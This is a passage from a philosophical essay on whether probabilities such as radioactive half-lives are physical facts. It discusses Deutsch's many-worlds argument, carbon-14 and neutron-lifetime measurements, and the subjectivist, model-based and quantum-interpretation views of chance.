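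Marletto says she is not defending the decision-theoretic approach, only clarifying its assumptions and where it applies. Her result would protect Deutsch's argument if another non-probabilistic theory of the right kind replaced quantum theory. It would not help if the replacement contained random events, because constructor theory excludes these from the start.

### Norms on both sides

Deutsch admits that the derivation of the Born rule itself relies on normative axioms, such as the assumption that a rational player will rank bets consistently. He also admits that applying these axioms to a situation is a further step that no scientific theory implies. He therefore classes the derivation as methodology, not science. Marletto shows that most of its premises can follow from physical principles, but her player still has to satisfy some axioms of rationality.

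This admission is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's claim that many-worlds theory is "testable through its physical assertions alone". Deutsch tests the theory by combining branch weights with axioms about rational choice and standards for good explanations, much as a physicist tests a stochastic theory by combining probabilities with a rule about frequencies. Both need norms to reach a verdict on the theory they are testing.

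Deutsch can still say that his norms are more general, because ranking bets inconsistently is irrational whatever the laws of physics are, whereas the rule about frequencies applies only to theories that contain probabilities. This point has some force, but a believer in chance could also adopt a general norm, such as preferring theories that made the evidence more probable. That norm would cover deterministic theories too if anything they imply is given a probability of 1. Deutsch would reply that "more probable" has no factual meaning. That reply would rely on his claim that probabilities imply only other probabilities, so the complaint about special rules would not be a separate argument.

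### If many-worlds theory is false

Several parts of the case do not depend on many-worlds theory: the claim that probability statements form a closed system, the definition of expectation, and the explanation of why random models work for dice. The account of quantum frequencies does depend on the theory, because it needs the branch weights.

Deutsch describes an experiment that could decide between many-worlds theory and the GRW theory. In principle, physicists could arrange for interference in a system so large that, according to GRW, it would almost certainly collapse before the interference occurred. Many-worlds theory implies one definite result, but GRW permits several. Getting the definite result every time would refute GRW, while any other result, Deutsch says, would refute many-worlds theory.

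Deutsch says that if other results appeared with the frequencies that GRW implies, physicists would have a new problem, because a literally stochastic law could not explain those frequencies. He even thinks that they can reject such theories as bad explanations without doing the experiment. But by his own standard, a theory is refuted only when it has a good rival. If no stochastic theory can be a good explanation, the results would make many-worlds theory problematic but would not refute it unless someone found a good rival that did not involve chance.

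In these circumstances, it would be strange for physicists to reject GRW on the grounds that its numbers describe nothing, since it would have predicted the right frequencies in an experiment where its competitor failed. Someone betting on the results would still lose money by ignoring those numbers, and Deutsch could no longer use weights to explain why.

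## What measuring a half-life shows

Physicists measure half-lives, list them in tables and correct them when better data arrive, much as they do with masses. Several philosophers take this as the best evidence that at least some probabilities are physical facts, and Brown and Ben Porath quote three of them. Gillies wrote in 1972 that textbooks list an element's probability of decay alongside its atomic weight, that competent physicists agree on both, and that they determine the probabilities without making or even considering any bets. Maudlin wrote in 2007 that the half-life of tritium, about 4,499 days, does not depend on whether thinking beings exist. Wallace argued in 2012 that if probabilities were personal, it would be hard to see how anyone could measure them in a laboratory or be wrong about them. He thought a scientific realist who denied objective probabilities would have to revise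 existing science radically.

All three describe laboratory practice accurately. Whether the practice supports their conclusion depends on what the measurements involve.

### From counts to a half-life

Suppose physicists watch 10,000 identical atoms for an hour, and 5,000 of them decay. The obvious estimate of the half-life is one hour. If that is correct and the atoms decay independently, the number of decays in an hour has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2), or 50. The half-life *T* follows from the share *S* of atoms that survive for a time *t*:

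*T* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*S*)

An error of 50 in the count changes the half-life *T* by about 1.4 per cent, or 52 seconds. For a player who bets on one such atom for 0.263 hours, the probability of losing is then between about 16.4 and 16.9 per cent, and the expected loss is between £8.09 and £8.57. With a million atoms, the uncertainty in the half-life would fall to about 5 seconds.

Carbon-14 decays too slowly for this method. Physicists instead count the atoms in a sample and the decays per second, and calculate

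half-life = 0.693 × number of atoms / decays per second

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Manov and Curtiss (1951), in *The Half-Life of Carbon 14*, worked with a solution that contained 3.132 × 10^14 carbon-14 atoms per millilitre, of which 1,280 decayed every second. This gives about 170 billion seconds, or 5,370 years. They recorded at least 100,000 decays at each setting of their counters, so random variation contributed only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent to the error of each count. Most of their stated uncertainty of 200 years came from the equipment. For example, after each count the counters needed about a thousandth of a second before they could register another.

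Other laboratories obtained very different results. The table below shows what some of their estimates imply for a player who loses £100 if a particular carbon-14 atom decays within 1,499 years and wins £10 otherwise.

| Year of estimate | Half-life in years | Probability of decay | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 4,700 | 19.8% | −£11.82 |
| 1948 | 7,200 | 13.4% | −£4.78 |
| 1949 | 5,580 | 17.0% | −£8.69 |
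| 1951 | 5,370 | 17.6% | −£9.35 |
| 1962 | 5,730 | 16.6% | −£8.24 |
| Current | 5,700 | 16.7% | −£8.33 |

*The Half-Life of 14C* (Kutschera 2019) gives the current figure, which has an uncertainty of 30 years. The 1962 figure comes from a conference of radiocarbon specialists, who considered it the best value available but kept calculating the ages of ancient objects with an older one, 5,570 years. This allowed time for further study before anyone republished all the existing dates. *Editorial Statement*, in the journal *Radiocarbon*, told readers they could convert the published dates by multiplying them by 1.03, so an object with a published age of 4,000 years would be about 4,120 years old. The journal's editors evidently distinguished the half-life they had agreed to use from the one they thought was correct.

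Physicists treat other half-lives in the same way. In the procedures that Nichols and Singh proposed for a standard database, evaluators begin by collecting every published measurement (*Proposed procedures/guidelines for ENSDF half-life evaluations*, 2015). *On some unsettled half-lives of AMS radionuclides* (2025) lists some half-lives whose measurements differ by more than their stated errors, and others that nobody has measured for over 50 years.

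### Two lifetimes for the neutron

The best-known disagreement concerns the neutron. Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after an average of just under 15 minutes. Physicists usually quote this average, the mean lifetime, and multiplying it by 0.693 gives a half-life of about 10 minutes.

In "bottle" experiments, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after various times. In "beam" experiments, they pass neutrons through an apparatus and compare the number of decays with the number of neutrons. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) gives average lifetimes of 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds for the bottle method and 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds for the beam method. The difference is 4.6 times its standard deviation. If the stated errors are right and follow a bell curve, a difference this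 large has a probability of about 1 in 240,000.

*Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap* (Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues, 2024) reports the most precise bottle result, 877.82 seconds with an error of about 0.3 seconds. The Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE*, a standard table of the measurements, gives an average of 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds. The Group leaves the best beam result out of this average and has increased the average's error by a factor of 1.8.

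Newer evidence from other methods also favours the bottle experiments. *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a beam experiment that counted electrons, whereas earlier beam experiments counted protons. It gave a lifetime of 877.2 seconds, with an error of about 4 seconds, but results under different conditions ranged from 870.9 to 884.8 seconds, and the team could not explain why they disagreed so much. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (Loverde, Saravanan and Weiner, 2026) estimates the lifetime from the helium that formed in the early universe. If neutrons lived longer, more would have survived to become part of helium nuclei. The lifetime inferred from the measured amount of helium is consistent with the bottle experiments and 2.4 standard deviations below the beam experiments.

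Physicists do not regard the difference as a coincidence. In September 2025, representatives of all the neutron-lifetime experiments then running met in Switzerland to discuss it, according to CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026). One suggestion was that about 1 per cent of neutrons decay in some unknown way that produces no proton. A bottle experiment would count these decays and the earlier beam experiments would miss them, so both results could be right. But Silagadze reports that experiments and neutron stars severely constrain the proposed decays into unknown particles, and none of the other explanations has won general acceptance.

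Fuwa and colleagues took a precaution that seems to support Wallace. Their calculation depended on the density of the helium-3 gas they used to count neutrons. They altered this density by a random amount of up to 10 per cent, and removed the alteration only after settling their methods, to avoid steering the analysis towards the answer they expected. Guarding against their own expectations would be odd if a lifetime were only an expectation.

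De Finetti could reply that the physicists were guarding against errors in their evidence. The errors that physicists find and correct are mostly mistakes about ordinary facts, such as how many atoms a sample contained or how many decays a counter missed. For example, the 1948 estimate of 7,200 years for carbon-14's half-life came from counting decays in solid samples, which Manov and Curtiss say generally requires larger and more numerous corrections than counting in a gas. A subjectivist can agree that a laboratory got such things wrong. According to de Finetti, people who then revise their probabilities are replacing one credence with another based on different evidence, and the old credence was not itself an error. The history of corrections therefore doesn't show that there is a physical probability in addition to the atoms and their decays. Showing that would require an error that could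 remain even if all the counts were right.

### An error that no instrument can remove

Such an error exists, but de Finetti used it to argue for the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Brown and Ben Porath quote, he said that the uncertainty in an ordinary measurement, such as weighing a lump of metal, comes from an imperfect connection between the theory and the facts, whereas when we measure a probability, the theory itself "obliges us to admit the possibility of all frequencies".

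A perfect balance would give the exact mass of the metal, but a perfect detector that counted every decay among 10,000 atoms would still leave the half-life uncertain by 1.4 per cent. If the half-life is one hour, the count after an hour could be 4,675, which would suggest a half-life of 66 minutes. The probability of a count that low is about 1 in 25 billion. All 10,000 atoms could even survive, with a probability of about 1 in 10^3010. Weighing also involves random errors, from vibrations for example, but a better balance reduces them. With a perfect detector, only counting more atoms would reduce the uncertainty in the half-life, and no finite number of atoms would rule out a misleading result.

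De Finetti was right about this difference, but it doesn't follow that half-lives are not physical facts. Suppose an urn contains 600 balls, some but not all of them white, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Any sequence of white and non-white draws is possible, however many white balls there are, yet the number of white balls is a physical fact. The urn is not puzzling, since anyone can open it and count the balls, but it is unclear what would correspond to opening the urn for a half-life.

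Brown and Ben Porath use de Finetti's point against Gillies's claim that physicists make no bets. They argue that physicists' confidence that their counts are not a fluke is itself a probability. If physicists based it on how often such experiments produce flukes, they would need to be confident that those experiments were not a fluke either, and so on without end. Brown and Ben Porath conclude that the confidence is a credence, and that believers in objective half-lives are "effectively betting" that the observed frequencies are typical. Saunders, who believes in chances, concedes that statistics measure a chance "only with high chance". Gillies avoids the bet, but he still needs something beyond the counts, namely a methodological rule for rejecting hypotheses that make the results too improbable.

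The physicist Richard Feynman went further in a textbook passage about coins, which Brown and Ben Porath also quote. He defined the probability of an event as our estimate of its most likely relative frequency in future trials. After *N* tosses with *H* heads, if the coin is roughly fair, an experimental physicist reports the probability of heads as

*H*/*N* ± 1/(2√*N*)

If a coin lands heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the estimated probability of heads is 0.500 ± 0.005. Feynman observed that calling the 0.005 an error suggests that there is a "true" probability, which we could compute if we knew enough. He saw "no way to make such thinking logically consistent" and thought it better to regard probability as in a sense subjective.

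Feynman's objection is sound for a coin that obeys classical mechanics, since someone who knew enough would not need a probability of 1/2. It is weaker for an atom on the textbook reading of quantum theory, where no further knowledge would replace the 1/2. Feynman did not mention quantum theory in the passage, so his remark doesn't settle what half-lives are. His definition also includes the words "most likely", which need an explanation.

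A subjectivist can keep the physicist's formula and give it another meaning. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees 5,000 of 10,000 atoms decay will have a credence of 0.500 that the next atom will decay within an hour. Their credences about the share of atoms that decay in a much longer series will have a standard deviation of 0.005. The reported error then measures how uncertain the person is about future counts, without assuming that a true probability exists.

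### Acting as if there were chances

Greaves and Myrvold, whose 2010 paper Brown and Ben Porath discuss, take a middle position that leaves open what chances are. They consider someone whose credences about a series of experiments are exchangeable and who has not ruled out any long-run frequency in advance. This person learns from the results which bets are best, and is certain that other open-minded people who regard the experiments as exchangeable would eventually settle on the same bets. Greaves and Myrvold say that if this is not the same as believing in objective chances, it is "something that serves the same purpose".

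This explains much of what impressed Gillies and Wallace. Physicists who begin with different opinions agree on a half-life once they have enough data. They also have a reason to investigate the neutron results. Someone who regards all free neutrons as exchangeable expects bottle and beam experiments to give the same lifetime, and will suspect the equipment or an unknown kind of decay when the results differ.

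Brown and Ben Porath doubt that any of this shows that chances exist in the world. They think Greaves and Myrvold have explained why rational people who learn from experience agree on probabilities. But they question whether those probabilities would exist without such people, as Gillies, Maudlin and Wallace require of chances. Brown and Ben Porath do accept as an objective fact that nature contains set-ups with fairly stable long-run frequencies. They compare chance with time. Choosing the right time variable makes the equations for each of the non-gravitational forces as simple as possible. This is a real feature of those forces, but Brown and Ben Porath are inclined to deny that time is a thing in its own right.

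They can therefore accept most of Maudlin's remark about tritium. Long before there were people, about half of the tritium atoms in any large group decayed within 4,499 days. A disagreement arises only if the frequencies are misleading. Suppose the true half-life of carbon-14 is 6,000 years, but by a huge fluke all the carbon-14 atoms in history decay as if it were 5,700 years. Anyone who believes in irreducible chances has to allow that this could happen. But physicists in such a world would do best to use 5,700 years in every calculation, and they could never discover that the true half-life was different. Laboratory practice gives no reason to think that there is a further fact about the half-life for them to get wrong.

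### Probabilities as predictions of models

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method. On this view, the probability of decay is not a property of the atom, nor is it primarily a matter of anyone's beliefs. A prediction method consists of an abstraction, which is a description that keeps only some of the facts about a situation, and a predictor, which is a function that turns this description into a number. For carbon-14, the abstraction could be "a carbon-14 nucleus", which leaves out the nucleus's age and location. The predictor would be the formula 1 − 2^(−*t*/5,700), which gives the probability that the nucleus decays within *t* years.

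Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of predicted events that occur. For example, ten forecasts of 0.3 and ten of 0.6 are calibrated as a set if nine of the twenty events happen. He proves that if someone's predictions are calibrated for each group of outcomes that matter equally to them, their total expected gain equals the total they actually receive. If the player makes the bet on the die 600 times, predicts a six with probability 1/6 each time, and sees exactly 100 sixes, the total loss is £5,000, which is 600 times the expected loss of about £8.33 per bet. The proof is simple arithmetic about a finite set of events and doesn't assume that chances exist.

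The proof assumes that the predictions are calibrated. Even a fair die has only about a 4 per cent probability of producing exactly 100 sixes in 600 throws, but Höltgen shows that approximate calibration is enough for approximately correct totals. Expecting even approximate calibration from future throws requires induction. A single prediction of 1/6 cannot be calibrated, because the number of sixes on one throw is either 0 or 1. Like Hoefer's argument, the proof therefore supports using 1/6 across many bets but not for the player's one bet.

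Höltgen also concludes that even supposedly objective probabilities depend on a model. This conclusion is convincing for gambling devices. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the usual odds, so those odds depended on what other gamblers had left out of their model. Radioactive decay is a harder case. On the textbook reading of quantum theory, no further fact about a carbon-14 nucleus would improve the prediction of when it will decay. Even if people chose the model, the impossibility of a better one would be a fact about carbon-14.

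Johnson had already proposed in *The Logical Status of Physical Probability Assertions* that a probability statement refers directly to an approximate model and only indirectly to reality. His main example is a large sphere in a box of small balls that constantly collide with it. Newton's laws determine the sphere's path, but a model in which the sphere moves at random gives nearly the same results when there are very many balls. The random model here approximates a deterministic system, so treating decay in the same way would require a deterministic theory of atoms.

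### One atom and its decay constant

A half-life is defined as the time in which a single nucleus has a probability of 1/2 of decaying, so every half-life in a table is a claim about single nuclei. People often describe it as the time in which half of a sample decays, but Brown and Ben Porath point out that this can't be the definition, since half of an odd number of atoms is not a whole number. A physicist can also express a half-life as a decay constant, which is 0.693 divided by the half-life. For carbon-14 the decay constant is about 0.00012 per year, so a nucleus has roughly a 1 in 8,200 probability of decaying in the next year.

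Nuclear physics gives some support to the idea that this claim describes something in the nucleus. Carbon-14 lasts much longer than other light nuclei that decay by the same process, and standard calculations used to give far too short a half-life. Kutschera attributes the long half-life to the decay being exceptionally hindered. In 2011 Maris and colleagues used a supercomputer to show that forces acting among three protons or neutrons at a time could account for it, as Brown and Ben Porath note. These forces act within each nucleus, and would do so even if only one carbon-14 atom had ever existed. Calculating a half-life from them is the closest we can come to examining the source of the probability directly.

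The calculation produces amplitudes, not a count like the number of balls in an urn, and physicists need the Born rule to turn them into a probability of decay. The meaning of the decay constant for a single atom therefore depends on the interpretation of quantum theory. If the theory is stochastic, the constant can be a propensity of the nucleus, and the friend's 1/6 can be a fact about the player's atom. In Bohmian mechanics, the constant describes what is typical of large groups of carbon-14 atoms. In many-worlds theory, it is the rate at which weight passes from branches where the atom is intact to branches where it has decayed. QBists regard even the amplitudes as someone's beliefs. Physicists who hold any of these views expect practically the same counts from the same sample, so they can all use the same table of half-lives.
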